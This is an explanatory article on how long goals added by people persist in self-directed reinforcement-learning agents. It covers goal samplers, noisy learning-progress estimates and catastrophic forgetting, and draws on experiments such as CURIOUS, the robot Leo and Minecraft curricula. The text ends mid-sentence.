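# How long human-added goals last in agents that choose their own practice

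## What is a self-directed learning agent, and how can a person add goals to it?

A self-directed learning agent is a machine-learning system that chooses its own goals, practises them and checks for itself whether it has reached them. Researchers also call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". The idea comes from developmental robotics, a field that models learning in machines on learning in children. Most recent versions use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Usually an engineer defines that reward in advance for one task. A self-directed agent instead computes its own reward from how well the result of its actions matches the goal it chose.

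A person can still add goals for things they want the agent to learn. The agent then decides how much to practise them alongside the goals it has found or invented itself. No known study directly measures how long human-added goals last. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from work on training curricula, forgetting, robots with human teachers and the training of language models.

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* for combining an agent's own goals with goals from people. An agent that decided everything without regard for what people need would be useless and perhaps dangerous, while one that waited for instructions at every step would hardly count as intelligent. They propose an agent that sets its own goals but remains open to teaching, which can change how it represents goals and how it selects among them. Most of what can happen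 to a human-added goal happens when the agent selects among its goals.

### The parts of the agent

GANGSTR, the agent in *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), is a clear example of a self-directed learning agent. It controls a simulated robot arm facing five blocks, and each goal is an arrangement of those blocks. The agent describes an arrangement with 30 yes-or-no values, three for each of the ten pairs of blocks: whether the two are close, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. These values allow about a billion combinations, of which about 70,000 are physically possible, including a tower of all five blocks.

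In reinforcement learning, a goal needs more than a description. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it as a pair

g = (z_g, R_g),

where z_g is a compact code for the goal and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards it. For the arm, z_g is the list of 30 values and R_g checks the blocks on the table against that list. Anyone who adds a goal has to supply both halves or rely on the agent to work out the missing one. With a description but no test of success, the agent has nothing to learn from.

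The agent acts through a goal-conditioned policy, a function that takes in the current state of the world and the code of the current goal and returns the next action. Given the same five blocks on the same table, the agent moves differently depending on the goal. A single neural network usually serves every goal, so practice on one arrangement can improve or worsen the agent's performance on another.

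The goal pool is the set of goals the agent can currently choose from. GANGSTR starts with no knowledge of its possible goals. It moves at random and adds each arrangement it happens to produce to the pool. A goal sampler then gives each goal in the pool a probability of being practised next. GANGSTR's sampler gives every arrangement found so far the same probability, while other samplers give higher probability to goals of medium difficulty or goals on which the agent is improving.

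Competence is the probability that the agent achieves a given goal when it tries. The agent cannot observe this number and has to estimate it from past attempts. GANGSTR keeps a running success rate for each move from one arrangement to another. The rate starts at 0.5, and after every attempt the agent updates it:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × outcome,

with an outcome of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To judge a longer route, it multiplies the rates of the moves along the way. The update is slow. By simple arithmetic, a hundred successes in a row lift an estimate from 0.5 to only about 0.82. That matters for any agent whose sampler reads such estimates, because the sampler will respond to what the agent has recorded about a goal, which may lag well behind what the agent can now do.

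Colas and colleagues describe the training loop in their survey. The agent observes its starting state, samples a goal, acts with that goal as an input to its policy, and stores what happened. Then it draws a batch of stored experience, relabels some of it as if the agent had been aiming at a different goal, computes the rewards and updates the policy. It may also update its goal codes, achievement functions and goal sampler. An episode is one turn of this loop, from choosing a goal to the end of the attempt. Because of the relabelling, a failed attempt at one goal can still teach the agent about another, so a goal may keep receiving some training even if the agent never chooses to practise it.

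Self-direction is a matter of degree. The survey counts an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even from a list that engineers fixed beforehand, so an agent still qualifies if a person wrote some of its goals. People also write the rules it uses to select them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that these agents still depend on an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, to define progress. A human-added goal competes under that signal like any other goal, unless the designer makes an exception for it.

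### Describing, proposing and naming

One way to add a goal is to describe something the agent has just done. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent named IMAGINE that learns this way in a small two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. It can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them food or water. At the end of an episode, a simulated partner, standing in for a human caregiver, describes what the agent has achieved in sentences such as "grasp red cat". The agent stores each sentence as a goal. It also uses the sentences, paired with the scenes they describe, to train its achievement function, which judges whether a goal has been met.

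In an earlier system, described in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (2019), the partner works from a fixed list of potential goals and returns the descriptions that fit what the agent did. A person cannot use this method alone to ask for something that has never happened. The list may hold dozens of things that a person would like the agent to learn, but the agent receives each description only after it has achieved that goal through its own exploration.

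A person can add goals to the agent by proposing them. In the protocol that *Help Me Explore* is named after, a simulated partner suggests block arrangements during training, including ones the agent has never reached, and the agent stores the proposals it fails so that it can practice them later. The partner gives each goal in the agent's own format, so the agent can use it directly, whereas a person's ordinary English would first have to be translated into that format.

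Language-model agents accept goals as plain text. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) takes in a user's prompts and feedback, then sets the task it will actually attempt. *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society of such agents, separates long-term goals from short commands such as buying a commodity or sleeping for a while. According to the paper, long-term goals steer an agent over many cycles without further intervention because the agent redoes its highest-level plan only when circumstances change greatly. This claim concerns which plan the agent follows, and leaves open how well the agent retains any skill the plan requires.

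A person can also name a goal while the agent is looking at it. The robot Leonardo, or Leo, learned partly in this way.

### Leo: suggestions against drives

In *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, Thomaz and Breazeal gave the robot Leo two internal drives, each a number between 0 and 1. The novelty drive rises after an unfamiliar event, and keeps rising for longer if the event has been rarer. The mastery drive is Leo's average confidence in the tasks it could start from the current state. Its confidence in a task is the fraction of its attempts that succeeded.

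Three behaviours compete for control of the robot. When novelty is high, Leo tends to create a new task whose goal is the change it has just seen. When mastery is low, it tends to practise a task it already knows. When novelty is low or mastery is high, it tends to explore, even if a known task is available to practise. This last rule already contains the problem of the mastered goal, because Leo's design pushes it towards something else as it gets better at its tasks.

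The human partner influences this competition. If the person says "Look Leo, it's X", Leo becomes more likely to create a task from the latest change, and it labels that task X. If the person suggests an action, Leo becomes more likely to explore, and when it explores, it tries that action first. Thomaz and Breazeal deliberately treat the request as a suggestion rather than an interrupt, so Leo may still practise an old task or attend to a new event instead.

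In one demonstration, Leo had a toy box that changed colour when pressed and whose lid slid open or shut only when the colour was right. Working alone, Leo built four tasks in its first 50 actions, covering the open, closed, green and red states, but did not generalise any of them. With a human partner, it built six tasks. Five of the six came from actions the person had suggested, and the person had labelled four of them. Leo also learned, for example, that it could turn the box red whether the lid was open or shut. The demonstration compared only one session of each kind, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect usually is.

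Thomaz and Cakmak's *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* provides a better measure, from an experiment in which nine people taught Leo to use a harder puzzle box. They were to make sure that Leo learned to turn the light blue, open the lid and play a song. Leo reached one of these goals after an average of 3.56 actions in guided sessions, against 11.2 when learning alone. Guided sessions also left Leo with fewer tasks, 7.55 against 10.4, but with more tasks related to the goals that people had taught. In later tests, Leo could open the lid from an average of 1.56 of five starting states using the guided task sets, against 0.58 using the self-taught ones. Even with guidance, that is less than a third of the starting states.

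No teacher concentrated on the song, the most complex of the three goals, although it was in their instructions. A goal that a person plans to teach can therefore fail before the agent has a chance to drop it.

### Four senses in which a goal can last

Suppose that a goal does get in. "It lasted" can then mean any of the following.

- Presence: the goal is still in the pool, so the sampler could choose it.
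- Practice: the agent still spends episodes on it.
- Retention: the agent can still achieve it when someone asks.
- Influence: the goal still shapes what the agent learns next.

An agent can keep a goal and still not practise it. If GANGSTR's arm has found all of its roughly 70,000 arrangements and chooses among them with equal probability, there is about an 87 per cent chance that a particular arrangement will never be the target in 10,000 episodes. This figure is calculated from the design and is not a reported measurement.

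An agent can keep a skill after it stops practising it. If the arm has learned to put the red block on the green one reliably, it may be able to do so tomorrow without further attempts, and a person who wanted the stack has lost nothing. Leo's task sets were tested after the learning sessions had ended, which shows that an agent can carry out a goal it is not currently practising. The tests do not show that the skill would survive a long period of learning other things. Leo kept separate action values for each task, whereas an agent with one shared network can lose an old skill while it trains on new goals.

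An agent can also keep practising a goal without gaining any skill. IMAGINE invents new goals by swapping words in sentences it knows, and some of the results, such as "grow red lamp", are impossible in its world. Only about 45 per cent of the goals it imagined were achievable, but the rest stayed available for practice. A person who did not know the rules of that world could easily add an impossible goal too, and a log of episodes would show it in regular use.

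Influence is the hardest of the four to see because it appears in other goals. In IMAGINE, the partner described animals growing but never mentioned that plants could grow. The agent swapped words to form goals such as "grow green tree", and once it started to pursue them, it learned to bring plants water instead of food. Colas and colleagues also tried a partner that spoke only in the first tenth of the episodes. Agents that imagined goals still did significantly better on goals the partner had never described than agents without imagination whose partner spoke throughout. The test used five training runs per condition. It separates a goal's influence from the person's continued presence, but not from the presence of the goal, because the early sentences stayed in the pool.

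The block-stacking arm suggests a clearer case. GANGSTR reaches difficult arrangements through easier ones, so it can build a three-block tower on the way to a five-block tower even during a period when the sampler never picks the three-block tower as a target. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023) describes self-directed agents in general as using mastered skills as stepping stones in this way. A person's goal could therefore disappear from the practice record and still contribute to most of what the agent does. This conclusion is an inference. Testing it would require training the same agent with and without the goal and comparing what each went on to learn.

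### A running example

Suppose, for example, that a robot has 200 goals in its pool. A person added four of them, and the robot found the other 196 itself. The robot practices in blocks of 10,000 episodes and makes one attempt at one goal in each episode.

The sampler mostly chooses goals by learning progress, the recent change in competence on each goal. It also spreads a fraction of practice, called the exploration floor (ε), evenly over the whole pool. Here ε = 0.2, so 2,000 episodes in each block are spread evenly. Each of the 200 goals gets 10 of these episodes, so the four human-added goals together get 40, or 0.4 per cent of all practice.

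If the sampler ignored learning progress and chose every goal equally often, each would get 50 episodes per block, and the four human-added goals together would get 200, or 2 per cent of the total. The other 8,000 episodes can give the human-added goals far more than this equal share or leave them with a fifth of it, depending on how much progress the robot records on those four compared with the other 196.

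## How do goal samplers decide how often each goal is practised?

In their survey, Colas and colleagues sort the common goal samplers by whether they favour goals on which competence is changing, goals of intermediate difficulty, or goals the agent has rarely reached. Each sampler uses the agent's record on a goal to compute a score, then converts that score into the probability of choosing the goal, regardless of who added it.

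### The CURIOUS rule

The running example uses the sampler from *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019). The agent in that paper controls a simulated robot arm with two cubes in front of it. Its goals are grouped into what the paper calls modules: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. Each module contains a continuous range of goals, one for every target position. The agent first samples a module using the rule below, then picks a target within it at random.

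In about one episode in ten, the agent tests itself on a randomly chosen module and target, without the random noise it normally adds to its movements to explore. It records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Only these self-evaluation episodes count towards the estimates.

The agent's estimate of its competence on module i is the average of its last l results there:

C_i = (sum of the last l results) / l.

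Learning progress is the difference between that average and the average of the l results before them:

LP_i = C_i (latest l results) − C_i (previous l results).

The probability of choosing module i, out of N modules, is then

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| / Σ|LP|,

where Σ|LP| adds up the absolute learning progress of all N modules. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a module on which the agent is getting worse attracts as much practice as one on which it is improving at the same rate. The term ε/N is each module's share of the exploration floor.

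Colas and colleagues set l to 300 and ε to 0.4. In a hypothetical example, competence has stayed at 90 per cent on reaching, risen from 50 to 70 per cent on pushing and from 10 to 20 per cent on placing, and stayed at zero on stacking. This ε splits 40 per cent of practice evenly among the four modules, so each gets at least 10 per cent. The other 60 per cent is divided between pushing and placing in proportion to their gains, which brings pushing to 50 per cent and placing to 30. Reaching, which the agent has nearly mastered, and stacking, which it cannot do at all, both stay at 10 per cent because competence on neither has changed.

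At the start of training every LP is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. CURIOUS therefore begins with equal probabilities.

The estimate lags, as GANGSTR's running success rate does. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages keep the agent practising modules it has already mastered and slow its response to modules that have just become learnable. A robot would therefore keep practising a human-added goal for a while after mastering it, and would not give it extra practice until some time after starting to improve at it.

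### What changes with single goals

If the same rule scores single goals, each goal's minimum share of practice becomes very small. A stalled module in CURIOUS gets 0.4/4, or a tenth of practice, while a goal with zero learning progress in the running example gets only 10 episodes in 10,000 (0.2/200). The example's numbers are illustrative but realistic. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, trained an agent on 256 goals described in text in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting. Their standard learning-progress sampler spread 20 per cent of practice evenly, or just under 8 episodes in 10,000 for each goal.

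Evidence about each goal also becomes scarce. Suppose the robot runs 1,000 self-evaluations alongside each block of 10,000 practice episodes, and uses two windows of l = 50 tests each. With four modules, each module would get 250 tests per block and fill both windows in less than half a block. With 200 single goals, each goal would get five tests per block and take 20 blocks to fill them. A human-added goal could go from hopeless to mastered in that time, before the sampler had properly measured its progress. The robot could also count practice attempts as tests, but a goal practised at the minimum rate would supply only ten per block.

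Pappalardo and colleagues describe the same weakness in general terms. Estimates of past progress are noisy and often stale, and they cannot help the agent choose among goals on which it has not yet made progress. Some methods re-test every goal at each step, which requires extra episodes. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), the agent instead predicts its learning progress, in a goal space far too large to test every goal.

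Pooling goals into modules provides more evidence for each estimate of learning progress, but the estimate doesn't show progress on any single goal. If a person asks the robot to push a cube into an awkward corner, and the robot has mastered pushing everywhere else, the module's learning progress is close to zero. The corner then gets only a small fraction of the module's minimum share of practice. In a module that is improving quickly, an impossible goal gets as much practice as the goals around it. Scoring each goal separately avoids both errors, but it takes longer to gather enough evidence.

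Other systems have applied learning progress to single tasks but estimated it differently. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items in Minecraft. They kept a running average of the success rate for each item, smoothed it again to get a slower average, and used the difference between the two as learning progress. This estimate uses a task's whole history, with older results counting for less, but it still lags behind the true rate of change.

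They also gave extra weight to progress at low success rates, because they wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few. *OMNI* (2023), which builds on their method, passes both averages through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

before subtracting them. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent then counts for about 13 times as much as a rise from 80 to 90 per cent. Under this version, a human-added goal loses most of its claim on practice well before the agent has mastered it. If the person needed the robot to succeed 99 times in 100, the last stretch would be the worst supplied.

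*OMNI* also converts scores into probabilities differently, in a way that favours stalled goals. It measures how many standard deviations each task's score is above or below the average, then puts the result through an S-shaped function that never reaches zero. If zero progress were one standard deviation below the average, a stalled task would still get a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 for an average task. The CURIOUS formula would give the same task only the floor. Two agents that both "follow learning progress" can therefore differ widely in how often they practise a stalled goal.

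### Favouring middling success

Difficulty-based samplers look at the level of competence and ignore its direction. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define goals of intermediate difficulty as those whose success rate p satisfies

0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9,

and aim to sample evenly among them. Below the lower limit the agent succeeds too rarely to learn much, and above the upper limit the authors would rather it moved on to new goals. They estimate p from the attempts made in the previous round of training. The exact limits mattered little: they report essentially the same results with any lower limit up to 0.25 and any upper limit from 0.75.

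A smoother rule scores each task by

p × (1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call this learnability. They read p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, so that the product is an expected improvement. Their method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of each training batch comes from those and half from fresh random levels. The measure is still current, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it to check whether a curriculum is supplying levels the agent can learn from.

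Rutherford and colleagues found that popular samplers did not work as intended. Their designers wanted them to favour levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible performance. They could not compute that gap, so they used approximations, but these followed the success rate instead. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. A sampler's formula may therefore not show how often an agent practises a human-added goal, so it helps to check the practice log as well.

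Reading 1 − p as room for improvement assumes that the agent could eventually succeed every time. Florensa and colleagues state a similar assumption, that if a goal is reachable, some policy reaches it reliably. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a counterexample from Minecraft, where an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If 20 per cent of episodes start there, the agent's success rate cannot exceed 20 per cent, however well it has learned the task. A difficulty-based sampler would therefore keep choosing jungle planks indefinitely.

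The success rate also has to be estimated, and with few attempts the estimate can remove a goal that deserves practice. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which selects reasoning questions for training a language model, gives the chance that G attempts all turn out alike:

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the robot's true success rate on a goal is 10 per cent, it has about a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts that the floor provides. The goal would then look the same as an impossible one, and both difficulty formulas would drop it, even though the robot can sometimes reach it. Without an exploration floor, the robot would make no further attempts that could correct the mistake.

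An estimate can also mislead by averaging over different goals. *Goldilocks RL* points out that a predicted success rate near one half may be an average over similar questions, half of which the model always solves and half of which it never solves, rather than the rate for the question itself.

Self-directed agents still favour goals of intermediate difficulty. The agent in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) sets its own goals and does this, but it gets several episodes to adapt to each goal, and only the last few count towards the success rate. A goal that it fails at first and then learns to reach would count as easy.

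### Favouring rare visits

Novelty-based samplers need no estimate of competence at all. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *First Go, then Post-Explore*, count how many times the agent has visited each goal, n(g), and choose goals with probability

p(g) = (1/n(g))^τ / Σ(1/n)^τ,

where the sum runs over the whole pool. The setting τ controls how strongly the rule favours rare goals, and τ = 0 makes all goals equally likely. With τ = 1, a goal the robot has visited 10 times gets 100 times as much practice as one it has visited 1,000 times.

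Samplers that favour rarely visited goals count every visit, even when the agent was aiming for something else. If a person asks for a three-block tower and the robot passes through that arrangement while building taller ones, the tower's count rises and the robot practises it less, even if it has never chosen the tower as a goal. The count also depends on which situations the agent treats as the same. One sampler in *GRIMGEP* (2020) shrinks each camera image to 3×3 pixels and counts the shrunken images. A person's goal that differs from a familiar scene only in a small detail would get that scene's high count.

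Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, handle goals that are too numerous to count, such as camera images. They train a model to estimate how common each state is, q(s), and give each state the agent has visited the weight

q(s)^α, with α below zero.

This looks like the rule of Yang and colleagues but has a milder effect. Common states appear many times among the visited states, and with α = −1 their low weight cancels their large number. The method then tends to choose every reachable state equally often, which in the running example would mean 50 episodes per block for each goal. Pong and colleagues' robot learned to open a real door this way, without a reward designed for that task.

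Both methods draw goals from states the agent has already visited. If a person adds a goal the agent has never reached, n(g) = 0 and the formula fails. The designer has to choose a starting count, which largely determines how often the goal is practised. An impossible goal that starts at 1 stays at 1 while every other goal's count grows, so it takes an ever larger share of practice. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) identifies a related fault in sampling by inverse visit counts, which gives too much practice to states that are very hard to reach. The MEGA sampler also prefers rare goals and, according to *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023), needs a threshold on estimated reachability to remove those the agent probably cannot achieve.

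### Five kinds of goal under the three rules

The table applies each rule to single goals, assuming accurate estimates.

| State of the goal | Learning progress (CURIOUS formula) | Middling success, p(1 − p) | Rare visits, 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Floor only, until there are enough results to compare | None until the first success, then rising | High once reached; before that, depends on the starting count |
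| Improving | High, in proportion to the speed of change | Rises to a peak at 50 per cent success, then falls | Falls as visits accumulate |
| Mastered | Floor only, after a lag | None | Low, because visits are many |
| Stuck at half success | Floor only | The maximum, indefinitely | Falls as visits accumulate |
| Impossible | Floor only | None | The maximum, if the goal is in the pool at all |

Designers often add an exploration floor to the difficulty rule too, so goals that would otherwise get no practice get only the floor amount. Pappalardo and colleagues did this when they compared samplers that differed only in how they shared out practice. With all 256 goals equally important, and five training runs per sampler, learning progress gave higher average success across the whole set than either even sampling or intermediate difficulty. However, a sampler can do well on that average while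 neglecting any particular four goals.

### When the measured progress is noise

The entry for a goal stuck at half success changes once the estimates contain errors. Suppose the robot succeeds at a goal exactly half the time and is not improving. In a window of 50 attempts it will rarely score exactly 25, and two successive windows will usually differ. The variance of the success rate in one window is p(1 − p)/l, and the difference between two independent windows has twice that:

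2 × 0.25/50 = 0.01.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.1. Ignoring sign, the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.08. The sampler therefore records an absolute learning progress of about 0.08 on a goal even when the agent's success rate is not changing. A goal with a success rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent gives the same result every time, so it shows no spurious progress.

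For any success rate, the average spurious progress is approximately

2 × √(p(1 − p)/(πl)).

This is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the score that *Goldilocks RL* uses to find questions of intermediate difficulty. When the agent is learning little, a sampler based on absolute learning progress therefore behaves much like one that favours intermediate success rates, and it too tends to pick goals on which the agent has stopped improving.

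This noise can have a large effect on practice. Suppose 20 of the robot's 200 goals are improving, each with a true |LP| of 0.2, while 80 are stuck at 50 per cent success and the other 100, including the four human-added goals, are at exactly 0 or 100 per cent. The improving goals contribute 4.0 to Σ|LP|, and the stuck goals contribute 6.4, all of it noise. Of the 8,000 episodes that follow learning progress, about 4,900 therefore go to the stuck goals, on which the robot is learning nothing. Each stuck goal gets about 72 episodes per block in total, and each human-added goal gets 10.

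If the robot succeeded at one of the human-added goals 95 per cent of the time instead of 100, the occasional failures would produce a spurious |LP| of about 0.03, enough to raise that goal's practice from 10 episodes to roughly 36.

Longer windows reduce the noise. With l = 300, the setting in CURIOUS, the spurious progress on a half-mastered goal falls to about 0.03. But a longer window takes longer to fill and averages over older behaviour, so it misses recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues showed in a simulated example that the total error is smallest at an intermediate interval.

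Marking the human-added goals as important would not by itself solve the problem. Pappalardo and colleagues show how a sampler can account for importance by multiplying each goal's expected progress by a weight. If a person gave the four goals ten times the weight of the others, the robot would practise them far more whenever it recorded progress on them. But while their recorded progress was zero, their weighted progress would also be zero, so they would still get 10 episodes each.

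## What happens to a human-added goal once the agent has mastered it?

Suppose the robot in the running example has mastered one of its four human-added goals, putting a cup on a shelf. It now succeeds every time, so its learning progress on that goal is zero and the sampler gives the goal only the floor, 10 episodes in every 10,000. The sampler is working as designed, because the robot has more to learn from other goals. The person loses nothing as long as the robot can still put the cup on the shelf when asked.

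### How a shared network loses a skill

The robot uses one neural network for all 200 goals, so a training update that helps it push blocks also changes the weights that control how it handles the cup. Because the robot practices the cup goal so little, few updates correct any damage. Researchers call a severe loss of skill of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In the CURIOUS paper, Colas and colleagues acknowledge that a single network is more prone to forgetting than separate networks for each kind of goal. They chose the single network because it learned faster, taking about 250,000 episodes instead of 450,000.

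CURIOUS uses the same learning-progress probabilities to choose which modules to practise and which to train on from relabelled old episodes. A mastered module therefore loses this training as well as new practice, so the old episodes protect it less than one might expect.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in language models that learn to solve reasoning problems. In the training method studied, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update favours attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, none is above average, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The other problems in the batch still change the model, which can make it worse at the one it had solved.

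### How much do agents forget?

In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) measured forgetting in a small grid world. They trained an agent to cross a room with obstacles until it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, then switched it to an empty room until its success on the crossing task fell to 10 per cent or less. Then they repeated the cycle. In all ten training runs, the agent lost and relearned the crossing skill every time. In six runs it took longer to forget as the cycles went on, while in the other four the rate of forgetting stayed roughly constant.

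This test is harsher than the robot's situation, because the agent got no practice on the old task and trained on only one other. Still, it shows that an agent can lose even a simple skill after reaching 80 per cent success.

Qin and colleagues looked for smaller losses during ordinary training. Among 1,275 checks on problems that a model had previously solved on every attempt, 269, or about 21 per cent, included at least one failure. Some of those failures may be chance. With eight attempts per problem, the usual setting in their experiments, a model with a constant 97 per cent success rate would fail at least once in a new set of eight about 22 per cent of the time:

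1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22.

Their controlled comparison is better evidence. Starting from the same saved model, they had it review the same mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the model that reviewed immediately. Chance failures affect both groups, so they cannot easily explain a gap that grows with delay.

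The same paper shows how an average can hide such losses. Under standard training, accuracy on a validation set levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. New successes offset these losses. A person who watched only the robot's average competence over 200 goals could likewise miss the loss of all four human-added ones.

The size of the loss varies widely. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites earlier forgetting scores of 6.4 to 56.1 per cent for mathematical reasoning, and examines whether agents that use tools over many turns forget similarly. There is less evidence for self-directed agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls retention the most underserved part of their evaluation, because most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks and so cannot measure what it forgets.

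### Signed and absolute learning progress

A sampler can respond to forgetting only if its score changes when competence falls. Signed learning progress treats any decline as zero, so if the robot's success with the cup drops from 90 to 60 per cent, a sampler that uses it still gives the goal only the floor. Absolute learning progress, which the CURIOUS rule uses, counts the same drop as 0.3, so the cup gets extra practice.

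Most experiments on this difference date from 2017 to 2021. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues trained a student system on tasks chosen by a teacher system. The teacher favoured tasks on which the student's score was changing fastest, whether up or down. In one experiment the student learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, with each number length as a separate task. Using the size of the change, regardless of direction, improved almost all of the teacher algorithms they tried, and some beat the best hand-designed curriculum. Each result was an average of three training runs.

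In that experiment, the teacher received the student's accuracy on every number length after each training step, so it could detect forgetting immediately. Testing a robot on every goal would take far more time. For reinforcement learning, Matiisen and colleagues therefore describe a version in which the teacher receives a score only for the task the student has just practised and compares it with that task's previous score. If the student forgets a task between practice sessions, the teacher can't detect this until it chooses that task again.

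They also trained a student to cross rooms separated by walls and lava in Minecraft, using five increasingly difficult tasks. The automatic curriculum matched a manual one, and training on the final task alone produced no progress. However, they discarded some unsuccessful runs and did not report a comparison of signed and absolute progress in the maze.

Kanitscheider and colleagues made that comparison in their much larger Minecraft experiment, which had 107 items. They also tested an exploration bonus, a small reward for collecting items other than the one requested. The dynamic version of the bonus excluded any item the agent could already obtain on request more than 10 per cent of the time, and restored the item if the success rate fell below that level.

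| Sampler | Exploration bonus | Items discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Even sampling | None | 17 |
| Even sampling | Fixed | 43 |
| Even sampling | Dynamic | About 70 |
| Signed learning progress | Dynamic | 79 |
| Absolute learning progress | Dynamic | 82 |

Most of the gain over plain even sampling came from the bonus. "Discovered" is a low standard, meaning only that the agent succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. Each condition had only one 21-day training run on 32 graphics processors, so a difference of three items between the two learning-progress samplers means little.

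The clearer difference was in stability. Under signed progress, the number of items the agent could obtain collapsed and recovered repeatedly. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle with the example of an agent that has learned to mine underground and then improves slightly at collecting saplings. The sampler chooses saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface and gets better at other surface items, which the sampler then also chooses more often. The agent's underground skills decay, but signed progress doesn't make the sampler choose underground items more often in response. Only 24 of the 107 items come from the surface, so the number the agent can obtain falls sharply.

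After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the sampler detected some improvement on underground items and returned to them. The agent then recovered quickly, which suggests that its network still held much of the skill. But a person who asked for an underground item during the slump probably would not have got it.

Absolute progress prevented these cycles because the sampler chose an old item more often when success on it fell, before the agent forgot it completely. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that sporadic practice on old items was enough. Their sampler was designed to put 90 per cent of practice on roughly a fifth of the tasks. The other 10 per cent, spread over about 86 tasks, gives each one 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent floor for each of the robot's goals. This is encouraging for human-added goals, but an item could fall from 95 to 10 per cent success and still count as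 discovered.

### Recovery from sudden losses

Colas and colleagues show one training run in which CURIOUS responded to forgetting. Around episode 80,000, the robot arm became worse at picking up and placing a cube while it was training on other modules. The recorded progress on the pick-and-place module rose, the sampler chose that module more often, and competence recovered. One run is not enough to establish whether the sampler caused the recovery, and the researchers could not trigger forgetting on demand.

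They therefore created a repeatable fault. After 237,500 episodes, they shifted the arm's perception of its second cube by 0.05 units, the margin of error allowed for a successful push. Success on that module dropped suddenly, which cut the average over all four modules by about a quarter. Over ten trials, agents using absolute progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose modules at random.

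The fault suited the method because it was sudden and large, and it affected one of only four modules, each with plenty of test results. The agent also had to adapt to a changed sensor, whereas an agent that has forgotten a skill has to restore its old behaviour.

*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) included a "forgetting student" among its tests of samplers. A simulated two-legged walker had to cross tracks with obstacles of varying height and spacing. Every 7 million steps of a 20-million-step run, the researchers reset the walker's network and emptied its stored experience. Over 32 runs per method, walkers taught with absolute learning progress had mastered an average of 41.6 per cent of the test tracks at the end of training, compared with 27.8 per cent with random selection.

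GoalGAN, the sampler that Florensa and colleagues built to favour intermediate difficulty, reached only 9.3 per cent. Romac and colleagues suggest that it kept drawing on a stored list of tracks that had been moderately difficult before the reset. The reset had erased everything the walker had learned, so it could no longer manage those tracks.

A method called ADR, which does not use absolute progress, also worked when given a suitably easy starting task. It widens its range of tasks when the agent does well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the agent does badly. It recovered quickly and reached 39.8 per cent because it responds to how well the agent performs, whether or not performance is changing. Without the easy starting task, it did worse than random selection.

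Resetting the network tests how well a sampler helps an agent relearn after it loses every skill at once. With a human-added goal, the robot could instead lose that one skill gradually while its performance on the other 199 goals stays stable or improves.

### What absolute learning progress misses

Absolute learning progress measures change in competence, regardless of its level. Suppose the sampler compares two windows of 50 tests, and the robot's success with the cup falls suddenly from 95 to 60 per cent and stays there. The recorded progress climbs to 0.35 as the newer window fills with results from after the fall, then returns towards zero as the older window fills with them too. After 100 tests both windows average 60 per cent, and the sampler has no record that the robot used to do better.

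This signal can be strong at its peak. In the noisy pool described earlier, with 20 improving goals and 80 stuck at half success, the cup would briefly get about 270 episodes per block instead of 10. If that restored the skill, absolute progress would have worked as intended. If it did not, the sampler would treat the cup like any other goal stuck at 60 per cent, with extra practice only from noise in the estimates. If the skill fell all the way to zero, the cup would return to 10 episodes per block, like an impossible goal, because constant failure produces no noise.

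The signal also arrives late. If there is one self-evaluation for every ten practice episodes, spread evenly over the pool, the delay before a goal has m fresh results is

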